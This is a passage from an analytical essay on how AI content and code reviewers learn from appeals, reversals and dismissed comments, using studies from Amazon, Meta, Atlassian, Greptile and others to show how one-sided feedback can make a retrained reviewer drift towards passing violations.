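*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, gives a much more detailed account of an AI system for appeals, in this case by sellers. A first human reviewer, the Maker, screens each appeal, and a second, the Checker, re-examines those that the Maker rejects. The system learns from disagreements between the two. Checkers often reversed a rejection because they had made a check that the Maker had not, such as looking up a supplier or verifying an invoice. The system therefore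 extracts the evidence from each past case, along with each reviewer's checks and conclusion. For a new appeal, it finds similar past cases, identifies the checks that resolved them and looks for evidence in the file that would allow the same checks. If evidence for an essential check is missing, it requests more information instead of ruling.

In an offline test, a language model given only the case file agreed with the Checker 70.8% of the time. Adding the option to request more information raised agreement to 87.5%, and the full system reached 95.8%. The test was probably very small, since the percentages match 17, 21 and 23 correct answers out of 24. The option to request information also gave the system another way to be right, because a request counted as correct when the Checker had relied on tools outside the file.

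The system then ran alongside human Checkers on live appeals, and agreed with them in 132 of the first 136 cases (97.1%). Du and colleagues' results for each type of decision imply that in three of the four disagreements, the system requested information and the Checker rejected the appeal. In the fourth, the system rejected a seller whom the Checker reinstated. The system never reinstated a seller whom the Checker kept blocked, but with only 47 reinstatements, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 6%.

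A decision that matches the Checker's can still be wrong, and the Checkers re-examined only rejections. If a Maker wrongly reinstated a dishonest seller, no Checker saw the case and the system had no correction to learn from. Appeals also miss errors in the seller's favor, because only flagged sellers appeal.

### Blind review

The simplest way to keep a decider from relying on the AI reviewer's opinion is to withhold it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a procedure at Meta for AI judges that assess customer-service chatbots. A person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the AI judge's label. If the two labels agree, the label stands. If they differ, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides, and top annotators audit a sample of these decisions. Each disagreement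 can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a better judge, so nobody assumes in advance that the AI was at fault.

Luo and Gao score a judge by its net detection rate, the share of real cases it detects minus the share of other cases it wrongly reports. For appeals, this would be the share of wrong flags that deciders reverse minus the share of right flags they reverse, or 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the invented example. At zero, deciders reverse right and wrong flags equally often, so the outcomes are worthless as labels. One of Meta's measures, whether a chatbot had failed through its own fault, scored −0.022 at its first audit, after more than a year of using the AI judges. Individual components had looked acceptable, and human reviewers had been making up for the judges' errors. The score reached 0.550 after repeated audits and revisions, but Luo and Gao had no control group and can't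 say which change helped.

They also report that the human labels eventually stopped disagreeing with the audit. They take this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the human reviewers' accuracy, not that the reviewers had become perfect. An operator whose second reviewers never disagree with the first should likewise suspect that the second review isn't measuring the first reviewers' accuracy.

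Blind review is harder to arrange for appeals, because a decider who knows that an item was appealed also knows that the reviewer flagged it. Mixing appealed items with unflagged ones would hide this. A blind decider also lacks the appellant's explanation, so the decider can record one judgment on the item alone and a second after reading the explanation. If the judgment changes, the operator knows that the explanation changed it and can store the explanation with the label.

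### An appointed opponent

An operator can also appoint a person or a second model to examine the appellant's case. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one independent critique is enough, since further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Their critic was free to agree with the solver, so the results don't support appointing an opponent who must defend every flag.

They recommend first testing whether the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For appeals, this requires past cases whose answers careful reviewers have already established. If either test fails, the critic adds cost and possibly false confidence.

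### A third outcome for unclear cases

A training set can leave out some cases, even though every appellant needs a ruling. When Sun and colleagues' three annotators disagreed, two senior reviewers discussed the case and decided it together. Sun and colleagues discarded recordings with quality problems rather than force a label on them. Amazon's request for more information serves a similar purpose and has the advantage that the appellant may supply what is missing.

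A decider can uphold or reverse the flag for the user and still record the item as "unclear" for training. Leaving out the unclear items makes the remaining examples easier than real appeals, so a reviewer tested only on those will look better than it is. Once someone has resolved the unclear cases, they should therefore go into a separate test set, much as Sun and colleagues kept theirs for a harder version of their test.

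### Goodwill reversals

A platform may restore an item for reasons unrelated to whether the flag was right. Constantin describes a community group organiser whose accounts Meta deleted over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts, and she got them back only after the New York Times intervened. If the hackers had posted forbidden material, the flag was right even though the owner was innocent, and it would be a serious mistake to label that material "acceptable" because she won.

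The remedy is to record each appeal's outcome for the user separately from the decider's findings about the item, and to train only on the findings.

| Reason for restoring the item or account | Label for the item |
|---|---|
| The reviewer misread the item | Acceptable |
| A new document shows that the item was acceptable | Acceptable, with the document attached |
| The user broke the rule, but the platform forgives it | Violating |
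| Someone else posted forbidden material from a hacked account | Violating |
| The decider can't tell and gives the user the benefit of the doubt | None |

The reviewer did not have the document in the second row when it flagged the item. If the training example leaves that document out, the reviewer learns to pass everything that looks similar, including listings whose sellers could never produce such a document.

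The record should also include the date and the procedure in force, because changing the procedure can change the labels even when the content stays the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated share of Instagram views that were of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work.

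## What retraining on appeal outcomes does to a reviewer

An operator retraining a reviewer on decided appeals must also choose how to treat the flags that nobody appealed. That choice can make the reviewer much more lenient or reinforce its existing mistakes, even if every appeal is decided correctly.

In the invented example, 1,000 of the 5,000 flags are on similar items, such as posts offering cheap weight-loss pills. Of these posts, 700 break the rules and 300 are acceptable, a true violation rate of 70%. The other 4,000 flags are on clearer cases, 95% of which break the rules. As before, 60% of wrongly flagged parties and 10% of rightly flagged ones appeal, and the deciders are wrong 10% of the time.

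| | Flags | Appeals | Reversed | Upheld | No appeal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating posts | 700 | 70 | 7 | 63 | 630 |
| Acceptable posts | 300 | 180 | 162 | 18 | 120 |
| Whole group | 1,000 | 250 | 169 | 81 | 750 |

Suppose the retrained model gives each of these posts a score equal to the share of the group's training labels that are "violating", and the reviewer flags any post scoring above 50%. A well-fitted model gives roughly this score to posts it can't tell apart, though real models don't sort posts into neat groups. The group's true violation rate is 70%, so its posts should stay flagged.

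### Rule A: train on appealed cases only

Under rule A, the operator ignores the 750 unappealed flags. That leaves 250 labels, 81 of them "violating", so the group looks 32% violating. The retrained reviewer releases the group, meaning it passes all such posts from then on.

To find the true violation rate, *r*, that a group needs in order to stay flagged, count the appeals per flag. Rightly flagged parties bring 0.1*r* appeals and wrongly flagged ones 0.6(1 − *r*). Deciders uphold 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and the upheld cases must make up more than half of all the appeals:

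0.09*r* + 0.06(1 − *r*) > 0.05*r* + 0.30(1 − *r*)

This simplifies to *r* > 6(1 − *r*), so *r* must exceed 6/7, or 86%. Because wrongly flagged parties appeal six times as often, violations must outnumber acceptable posts by more than six to one before they make up most of the appeals. The figure would be the same with perfect deciders. If wrongly flagged parties were twice as likely to appeal, the required rate would be 67%. If they were 24 times as likely, roughly what a form like the one on Reddit could produce in this example, it would be 96%.

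The clearer cases stay flagged, because deciders uphold the flag in 71% of those appeals. Once the reviewer releases the pill posts, it catches 3,800 violations instead of 4,500, so its recall falls from 90% to 76%. But its precision rises from 90% to 95% and its overturn rate drops from 42% to 29%, the same misleading improvement that a higher threshold produces.

Rule A can also make a reviewer too strict. If deciders side with the AI reviewer and uphold half of its wrong flags, upheld flags are a majority in any group that contains any violations. The reviewer can also become too strict if rightly flagged parties appeal twice as often as wrongly flagged ones, because a group then stays flagged whenever its true violation rate is above 33%.

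### Rule B: count every unappealed flag as right

Under rule B, the operator labels a flagged post "acceptable" only if an appeal succeeded and "violating" otherwise. The pill posts get 169 "acceptable" labels and 831 "violating" ones, so the group looks 83% violating and stays flagged. The decision is correct, but rule B would reach it for almost any group. A group escapes only if more than half of its flags end in reversal:

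0.01*r* + 0.54(1 − *r*) > 0.50

This requires a true violation rate below about 7.5%, so a group in which nine out of ten posts are harmless stays flagged. If the share of wrongly flagged parties who appeal fell from 60% to 55%, at most 49.5% of flags could end in reversal, and the reviewer would keep flagging even a group with no violations. Few real systems have appeal rates near 55%. Patients and providers appealed only 18% of the nursing-home denials that US inspectors examined, so rule B would count at least 82% of those denials as correct, whether or not they were.

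Reversals give only a minimum count of wrong flags, as Agarwal and colleagues stress, so it is a mistake to treat them as a complete list. Fraud researchers have a similarly incomplete list of frauds, because an account with no confirmed fraud may never have been audited effectively. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) therefore treats such accounts as unlabelled rather than honest, and estimates the chance that a real fraud goes unrecorded.

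The same idea would repair rule B if the operator knew that a wrong flag has a 54% chance of being reversed. Dividing the 16.9% of flags that deciders reversed by 54% gives 31%, close to the true share of wrong flags, 30%. But the operator doesn't know the 54%, and the correction assumes that every wrong flag has the same chance of being reversed. That chance is probably lower for people who distrust the platform or write poorly in its main language.

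### Rule C: suppress a pattern after three successful objections

Some systems skip the estimate and stop flagging a pattern once enough people have objected successfully. Several AI code reviewers do something similar with dismissed comments. With a limit of three successful objections, the reviewer stops flagging the pill posts after about 18 flags on average (3 / 0.169).

The rule counts successful objections but ignores failed ones and the majority of flags, which draw no objection. As long as deciders make any mistakes, every group eventually reaches the limit, and on a busy platform 18 flags may take only a few minutes. If nobody judges the objections and each one counts as successful, the pill posts reach the limit after an average of 12 flags, and a group made up entirely of violations reaches it after 30.

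The next table applies the three rules to groups with different true violation rates. Under rules A and B, the reviewer keeps flagging a group if the estimate is above 50%.

| True violation rate | Estimate under rule A | Estimate under rule B | Average flags until suppression under rule C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 10% | 46% | 6 |
| 30% | 15% | 62% | 8 |
| 50% | 21% | 73% | 11 |
| 70% | 32% | 83% | 18 |
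| 90% | 58% | 94% | 48 |
| 95% | 71% | 96% | 82 |
| 100% | 90% | 99% | 300 |

### The ratchet

Once the reviewer stops flagging a group of posts, no one appeals decisions about it, so the operator gets no new labels that could teach the reviewer to flag that group again. The group's true violation rate might rise from 70% to 95% as sellers of fake pills discover that their posts now stay up, but the appeal record would not change.

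Wrong flags are easier to undo than wrong releases. If the reviewer wrongly keeps flagging a group under rule A, the next batch of appeals may correct it. Even under rule B, the reversals stay in the log, where an operator who changes the rule can find them. Releases therefore accumulate, while wrong flags can be corrected.

Chance alone can make the reviewer release a group by mistake. Rule A should keep a group with a true violation rate of 90%, because deciders uphold the flag in 58% of its appeals on average. Suppose that each retraining uses only the group's latest 21 appeals, which come from about 140 flags. In 23% of such batches, 10 or fewer of the appeals fail, and the reviewer releases the group. Over ten retrainings, the reviewer has a 92% chance of releasing the group at least once. The risk is much smaller if the operator keeps all earlier appeals in the training set, because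 the average varies less as labels accumulate.

Reports from other users could restore a released group but, as with any miss, they may never come.

### When passed items count as acceptable

Retraining also requires examples of ordinary, harmless items. The easiest source is everything the reviewer has passed, labelled "acceptable". In the invented example, this yields 95,000 labels, of which only the 500 misses are wrong, an error rate of about 0.5% that looks harmless.

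However, the errors are concentrated where the reviewer is weakest. Suppose another 1,000 pill posts arrive after the release. The reviewer passes them all, and the operator adds 1,000 "acceptable" labels to the training set, 700 of them wrong. Together with the earlier appeals, the group now has 81 "violating" labels out of 1,250, so it looks 6.5% violating. The operator would need 1,089 more "violating" labels to get the group flagged again, and each further batch of 1,000 passed posts raises that number by 1,000.

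Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that train partly on their own earlier outputs. In their example, photographs could show either a nurse or a doctor, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier answer labels every new photograph "nurse", which increases the share of "nurse" labels in the next training set. Similarly, a reviewer that gives pill posts a score of 32% passes all of them instead of flagging 32%, so the violation rate in the new labels is zero.

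They also proved a limit on how far such a bias can grow. If each round adds *m* new human-labelled examples and *k* model-labelled ones, and a single training run adds at most *δ* to the bias already in its data, the total bias never exceeds

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × *δ*

With one human label for every nine model labels and a *δ* of two percentage points, the limit is 20 points. Without new human labels, there is no limit. The human-labelled examples must be drawn from the same mix of items as the original data. Appeals come from a different mix, so more of them would not lower the limit.

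Overall accuracy can hide a model's bias. In an image classification experiment, Taori and Hashimoto found that retraining on a growing dataset made the model both more accurate and more biased.

Measures that use only selected cases can be even more misleading. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider a lender that wants to approve creditworthy applicants from two groups at equal rates. Among approved applicants, the approval rate is 100% in both groups by definition, so the measured gap is always zero. Likewise, an operator who calculates recall from flagged items alone will always find that the reviewer caught every violation.

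### Reviewers that look up past decisions

Some language-model reviewers can repeat a recorded mistake without retraining, because the system shows them similar past cases along with the rules. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 65 refund, warranty and claim requests, chosen because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was inconsistent about them. In one, a guest wanted money back because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The models saw each request with three near-copies and their recorded decisions.

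When Yao and colleagues changed those recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" and nothing else, DeepSeek's approval rate rose by 39.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. The larger models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no detectable tendency to do so.

In a test closer to a working system, a keyword search chose three cases from a store of 780. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the wrong answers, or 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request. If an operator stores misses as approved cases, a reviewer like this one could start repeating those mistakes the same day.

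The obvious fixes did not work well. Warning DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and telling it to decide by the written criteria reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Showing the cases without their decisions created a different bias. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests when the cases shown deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because a borderline request looks weak beside a strong one. Even correctly labelled cases lowered agreement with human judges, by 19.7 points for Opus 5.5 and 15.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with showing no cases. The requests were close calls and the stored cases were artificial, so the effects on a real stream of mostly clear cases are probably smaller.

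### Apple tasting

Mathematicians have studied this kind of one-sided feedback since the early 1990s under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces it to a toy problem by Helmbold and colleagues, in which a worker in a packing plant learns to recognise bad apples by their appearance. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the worker can check an apple only by tasting it, and so never finds out which discarded apples were good.

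Helmbold and colleagues worked out how much this costs. Suppose that a learner who always finds out the right answer would make at most *M*₊ mistakes of the tasting kind and *M*₋ of the discarding kind. They showed how to convert it into a learner that finds out only by tasting and makes, on average over its random choices, at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

mistakes on *T* apples, as Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, report. If both numbers are 10 and there are 100,000 apples, the guarantee goes from 20 mistakes to 2,010. The converted learner occasionally tastes an apple that it would otherwise discard, and does so less often as time goes on.

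When a reviewer finds out the truth only about items it flags, the harm from this one-sided feedback depends on what it has to learn. If everything violates the rules except one unknown kind of item, the reviewer can flag everything, and a single wrong flag reveals the exception. If only one unknown kind violates the rules, the reviewer has to flag harmless items to find it. Both tasks are equally easy with full feedback, but Raman and colleagues prove that, with one-sided feedback, the unavoidable mistakes in the second task grow with the square root of the number of items. Most moderation resembles the second task because violations are rare. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner can choose which item to judge next but still gets no feedback when it predicts 0, the equivalent of not flagging an item.

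Appeals provide less information than tasting apples does. Tasting an apple always shows whether it is good, but only a quarter of the flags on pill posts lead to an appeal, and those appeals overrepresent wrong flags. Copying Helmbold's solution literally would also mean removing random posts to see who complains, which would be unfair. An operator can instead have someone check passed posts without punishing the people who wrote them.

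### How a learner gets stuck

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) prove in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that a learner can get stuck even if it starts with a random sample of correct labels. They study a "greedy" learner, which approves the cases its current model predicts will turn out well and retrains on the results. Suppose a tenth of loan applicants belong to a group that has nothing in common with the rest, and lending to them is only just worthwhile. If the starting sample happens to make this group look slightly too risky, the lender refuses them all. It then never sees whether they would have repaid, so its estimate never changes and its losses keep growing.

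The ratchet in rule A works the same way as the one in lending, but it produces the opposite error. A lender learns whether applicants would repay only by approving them, so it can go on refusing people who would have repaid. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) calls this bias "self-reinforcing". With appeals, the reviewer is corrected only on cases it flags, so the mistake that lasts is passing violations.

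| Setting | Decision that can reveal the right answer | Mistake that can become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Apple tasting | Tasting the apple | Discarding good apples |
| Lending | Approving the loan | Refusing people who would repay |
| Bail | Releasing the defendant | Detaining people who would not reoffend |
| Spam filtering, if users check only the inbox | Delivering the message | Hiding legitimate mail |
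| Appeals against flags | Flagging the item | Passing violations |

Not every greedy learner gets stuck. Jiang and colleagues compared one with their own method, which also approves uncertain cases to learn from them, on ten public datasets at two cut-offs each. With linear regression, their method reduced the total loss in all 20 comparisons, by 4% to 68%. With logistic regression, which is better suited to yes-or-no answers, the largest reduction was 43%, and in several cases there was practically none. They had also tuned their method to each dataset, which somewhat inflates its advantage. They cite an earlier study of spam filtering in which Sculley found that the greedy approach beat Helmbold's random tasting.

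The proof relies on a group that shares no features with the others. If pill posts resemble other medical scams that the reviewer still flags, labels from those scams can keep the pill posts' scores high. Successful appeals over pill posts can also lower the scores of similar scams.

### Repeated retraining with selective labels

In many settings the population also reacts to the model. Applicants learn what raises their credit score, and spammers learn which words trigger a removal. Researchers call this performative prediction, because the predictions change the outcomes they predict. Under suitable conditions, including a population that doesn't react too strongly, repeated retraining settles on a stable model that best fits the population it has produced. That result assumes the operator sees every outcome.

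*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) drops that assumption and returns to the lender who sees repayment only on approved loans. It proves that retraining on approved applicants can produce a model as far from the right one as any in the set of possible models, even if the population never reacts.

Their example has two types of applicant, a common one (90%) and a rare one (10%), and everyone repays. The model has one adjustable number, which can be zero or positive. At zero it approves everyone, which is the best fit to the full data. At any positive value it approves only the rare type and predicts that the common type will probably default. Suppose the lender starts with a small positive value. It then sees only the rare type, all of whom repay, and the best fit to those data is the largest value allowed. Retraining therefore raises the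 predicted probability that the common type will default to the highest the model allows, although the data include no one of that type.

The example is deliberately extreme, because a model with one more adjustable number could represent that both types repay. It shows what can happen rather than what usually does. The researchers' lending simulation, in which a lender retrained 400 times, each time with data on 100,000 applicants, is more informative. A method Valdrighi and colleagues tried, which reuses data from earlier rounds, performed almost exactly like training on the latest approved applicants alone. An archive of past appeals can reduce random fluctuations, but it has the same gap as the newest batch.

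Their own method assumes the worst, within limits, about applicants whose outcomes the lender can't see. Its results came close to those of a lender with complete information. But using it requires knowing how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, which the lender can't learn from approved applicants alone. When the researchers estimated this from data, they used a small set of applicants approved at random.

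### When drift happens and what stops it

Leniency drift is a fall, over successive retrainings, in the share of violations that the reviewer flags. It depends on how close the flagged groups are to the cut-off. Under rule A, groups with a true violation rate between 50% and 86% are at risk. A reviewer that flags only blatant cases may train on its appeals for years without much harm, while one that polices borderline speech could lose a large part of its coverage in one retraining. Drift occurs only if the operator leaves released groups unchecked.

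Keeping the original training labels slows the drift. Suppose the operator still has 500 correct labels for randomly chosen pill posts, 350 of them "violating", and each retraining adds the outcomes from another 1,000 flags for as long as the group stays flagged. The table shows the group's apparent violation rate under three policies. The reviewer stops flagging the group when that rate falls to 50% or below.

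| Retrainings | Original labels plus all appeal outcomes | Original labels plus reversals only | Original labels, all appeal outcomes and 250 new random labels each time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 57% | 52% | 61% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% (released) | 57% |
| 3 | 47% (released) | | 56% |
| 10 | | | 53% |

When the reviewer is retrained on the original labels and all appeal outcomes, it releases the group at the third retraining, when 750 appeals outweigh the 500 original labels. If the appeal data includes only the reversals, leaving out the 81 cases per round in which deciders upheld the flag, the reviewer releases the group at the second retraining.

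*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) supports keeping both upheld and reversed decisions. Yuan trained small language models to classify bank customers' questions, using only a record of whether each earlier answer had been right. Training on the right answers alone lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with training on both right and wrong ones, and it made the model overconfident. An operator who keeps only reversals makes the opposite omission, training only on wrong decisions. The experiment's feedback was also simulated and covered every answer, so the results don't show how to treat decisions that nobody appealed.

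New random labels, drawn from the group whether or not anyone appealed, stop the drift in this example. With 250 of them per round, the group's apparent violation rate levels off just above 51%. This is still far below the true 70%, because the appeals keep lowering the estimate, but the group stays flagged. Keeping it flagged takes at least about 220 random labels per round, or 0.88 correct random labels for every appeal outcome.

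The sample has to include passed items for the labels to keep coming after a release. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, propose the same safeguard for a different kind of gate, a low-compute model that decides which tasks a high-compute one should carry out. They warn that a gate with the wrong goal will suppress exactly the tasks that would reveal the error, so their design retrains it on a small sample of suppressed tasks.

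An operator might instead balance the appeal data by adding one confirmed violation from the same group for each reversal. This prevents drift, but equal numbers of "acceptable" and "violating" labels can only move a group's estimated violation rate towards 50%, not past it. If the original labels put a group at 70%, the reviewer keeps flagging it indefinitely, even if its true rate has since fallen to 20%. The reviewer therefore no longer learns from appeals which groups it should stop flagging.

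## Learning from dismissed comments in AI code review

Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, which colleagues check before the changes join the main code. An AI code reviewer reads the request and comments on particular lines. Each comment is a flag, and code that draws no comment has passed. The programmer can fix the problem, argue, vote the comment down or merge the change anyway. Several products use these responses to choose future comments. Nobody checks whether the programmer was right, so the products learn from overrides rather than from decided appeals.

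### How the products learn

Daksh, a co-founder of the code-review company Greptile, said in a December 2024 talk that the company's bot left as many as ten comments on a pull request with 20 changes, and that developers ignored all of them. Greptile sorted its past comments and judged 19% good, 2% wrong and 79% "nits", meaning true remarks that the developer didn't care about. Telling the model to make fewer nits also reduced the critical comments, and asking a model to rate each comment's severity gave almost random results.

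Greptile then built a filter from each team's reactions. It converted every comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for comments with similar meanings. The filter blocked a new comment that closely resembled at least three downvoted ones, unless it also resembled three upvoted ones.

Greptile's *Reducing Nitpicks* describes a rule that works without votes. The software compares the first and last versions of the code in each pull request to see which comments the developer addressed. Once developers have ignored a type of comment three times, the software suppresses that type. Comments about security holes, memory leaks, infinite loops, null pointer errors and missing checks on user input are exempt. The exemption protects a warning only if the software recognises it as critical, and Greptile's early experiments suggest this can be difficult. Greptile's *Training the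 Learning System* calls the lack of a reaction a "neutral signal", but comments that get no reaction still get lower priority over time.

Bito's *Implementing custom code review rules* describes the same limit. A developer's first objection creates a rule against that kind of comment, but the rule starts switched off. The third objection switches it on for one programming language in one code repository. Positive feedback has no effect, so praise from ten developers would not offset three objections. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a useful type of comment disappears under such a limit if the reviewer makes it often enough.

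Atlassian trains a model to filter its AI reviewer's comments instead of counting objections. It trained ModernBERT, a small open language model, on more than 53,000 comments that the reviewer had made on the company's own code. A comment counted as successful if the code's author later changed the line it was on. The model estimates the chance of such a change for each new comment, and the system posts only comments that score above a threshold. Atlassian retrains the model regularly, but a withheld comment can't prompt a change, so the company gets useful labels for low-scoring comments only if it posts some of them anyway.

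Whether a comment led to a code change is also a rough label for its quality. By Atlassian's count, only about 45% of human reviewers' comments lead to a code change, so the same label would count most human comments as failures. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* adds that developers are less likely to resolve design comments in the same pull request, because these often need broader changes or more discussion. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,791 comments by AI agents on open-source Python projects. They found that a ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment, and that long and complex comments were resolved less often. A model trained on such labels will tend to favor small fixes over warnings about design.

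Bugbot, from the coding-tool company Cursor, uses a wider range of signals. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* lists downvotes, developers' replies, and human reviewers' comments on problems that Bugbot missed. Bugbot turns these into candidate rules, compares them with new pull requests, and activates the ones that gather support. It can also disable an active rule if responses turn negative. Cursor announced the feature in April 2026 in *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*.

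The human reviewers' comments matter most here because they come from someone other than the author and can teach Bugbot to flag more. They are the closest thing in code review to a reporter appeal. Greptile's *Memory and Learning* also describes software that infers rules from team members' own review comments.

But a person has to notice a problem the AI reviewer missed before they can report it, and people may be checking details less. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as design and intent. Interviews suggested that this was partly because AI deals with low-level problems. If people leave those problems to the AI reviewer, they will report fewer of the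 ones it misses.

### Rejected comments that were right

An example that Bito published shows how a sound comment can count against the AI reviewer that made it. Sushrut Mishra, who writes about the product for the company, had built an expense tracker that used the length of the list as each new entry's ID. Bito's reviewer flagged this. Mishra called the suggestion "technically sound", since deleting entries can produce duplicate IDs, but rejected it because the app was small and stored its data in the user's browser. Duplicates can occur there too if users can delete entries, but the rejection still counted towards a rule against such comments.

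In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, and developers' replies to them in 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections | Could the comment be right? |
|---|---:|---|
| The problem doesn't exist | 43.3% | Only if the developer is mistaken |
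| The developer chose a weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% | Yes |
| The developer prefers another style | 18.3% | Yes |
| The suggestion is outside the pull request's purpose | 10.0% | Yes |
| Someone has already fixed or is addressing the problem | 4.7% | Sometimes |

For 7,570 comments, 24% of those in the study, developers denied that the problem existed. A system that treats every rejection as the reviewer's mistake would put the error rate at 56%, more than twice as high.

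Even the 24% relies on what the developers said. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a program might keep requesting new pages of data forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page, so this couldn't happen. That is a good answer if the server works as intended, but Lin and colleagues classified the reply without testing the software.

The 56% may be somewhat too high. A language model sorted most of the replies, with instructions to default to rejection when a reply neither accepted the comment nor called in a colleague. The study also covers only the 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that drew a reply. Developers who fix a problem may not reply, so the acceptance rate could be higher among comments without replies.

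Cynthia and colleagues found similar reasons in discussions of comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. Incorrect suggestions and deliberate design choices were the most common explanations for leaving a comment unresolved. But only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved comments had any reply, so a product that learns from unresolved comments has to infer the reason for the other 93%.

As reviewers improve, rejection may also become a less reliable sign that a comment was wrong. Over the 25 months that Lin and colleagues studied, the share of rejections due to trade-offs or preferences rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month, while the share due to invalid comments fell.

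Storing the developer's reason is one way to distinguish these cases. Loker (2025) explains in *Why emojis suck for reinforcement learning* that CodeRabbit saves developers' explanations as written instructions and retrieves them when it reviews similar code. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a reviewer correctly recommended that a function handle errors, and the developer replied that the project was only a prototype. Under their published rules, the products would treat this reply differently.

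| Product | Effect of the response |
|---|---|
| Greptile | Counts as one ignored comment. Three suppress the type, unless it is critical |
| Bito | Counts as one objection. Three switch on a rule against such comments |
| Atlassian | Gives the comment a negative training label, because the line didn't change |
| Bugbot | Can turn the reply into a candidate rule |
| CodeRabbit | Stores the explanation for use on similar code |

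A team that can read the instruction "no error handling in the prototype" knows it is out of date once the prototype becomes a product, but the team couldn't tell that from a count of three ignored comments.

### Missed bugs

In these accounts, no company reports whether its reviewer misses more real bugs after learning from dismissals, and no published study seems to have measured this. The companies' main figures describe the comments their reviewers posted. For example, Daksh reports that developers addressed 19% of Greptile's comments before the company introduced the filter and more than 55% within two weeks of its launch.

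The filter could produce that increase with or without removing useful comments. Suppose the reviewer would have made 100 comments, 19 of them useful. The filter could reach about 55% by keeping all 19 and 15 of the others, or by keeping 11 useful comments and nine others. In the second case, it would remove eight useful comments, but the published percentage would be almost the same.

Atlassian acknowledges that its earlier, simpler filters improved precision "albeit giving up recall", but does not say how much recall they lost. Zhao reports that Bugbot has been finding more bugs even as developers resolve a larger share of its findings. However, that progress came from offline experiments before Cursor introduced learned rules. Zhao also treats unresolved findings as false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons developers gave CodeRabbit.

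Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that those comments could be suppressed. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it picked out had been rejected. If developers would reject half of 1,000 comments, a filter with those rates would withhold about 640, including roughly 205 of the 500 that developers would have accepted or discussed (41%). Lin and colleagues recommend the method to developers who strongly want fewer unwelcome comments, but they did not count the bugs that such a filter would hide.

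A company should be able to count the bugs its reviewer misses before and after learning from dismissed comments by running it on pull requests with known bugs. Code Review Bench, as CodeRabbit describes it, includes a similar test that runs every tool on the same 50 pull requests and compares the comments with a list of known bugs. Because the learned rules differ between teams, known bugs from the team's own code would make a better test.

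### The case for fewer comments

Suppressing comments can lead developers to fix more bugs even if the reviewer flags fewer. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, 20 of them about real bugs, and developers read 30% of the comments and fix every bug they read about. They fix six. If a filter leaves 30 comments, 15 of them about real bugs, and developers read 80%, they fix 12. These numbers are invented, but Greptile's early users did ignore all comments once there were too many.

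Google had this problem with static analysis tools, programs that search code for known patterns of error. *Tricorder*, a 2015 paper by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, reports that several such tools had largely fallen out of use at the company. The reasons included false positives, poor integration into programmers' work, and trouble handling so much code. In 2014, only 35 developers used the command-line version of FindBugs, the most successful of these tools. Google's book on software engineering, available from Abseil, also argues that developers often won't want to use a tool that raises too many false alarms.

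Tricorder, the platform Google built after these failures, put a "Not useful" button beside each warning. The human reviewer could click "Please fix" to support the warning, and the author could click "Apply fix" to accept a suggested repair. Google used the clicks to calculate a score for each automated check:

not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)

Google put the check on probation if the rate reached 10%, and could switch it off if the rate exceeded 25%. Sadowski and colleagues call any warning a user chooses not to act on an "effective false positive", even if it is technically correct. They acknowledge that clicks are an imperfect measure, because developers may ignore a warning without clicking anything.

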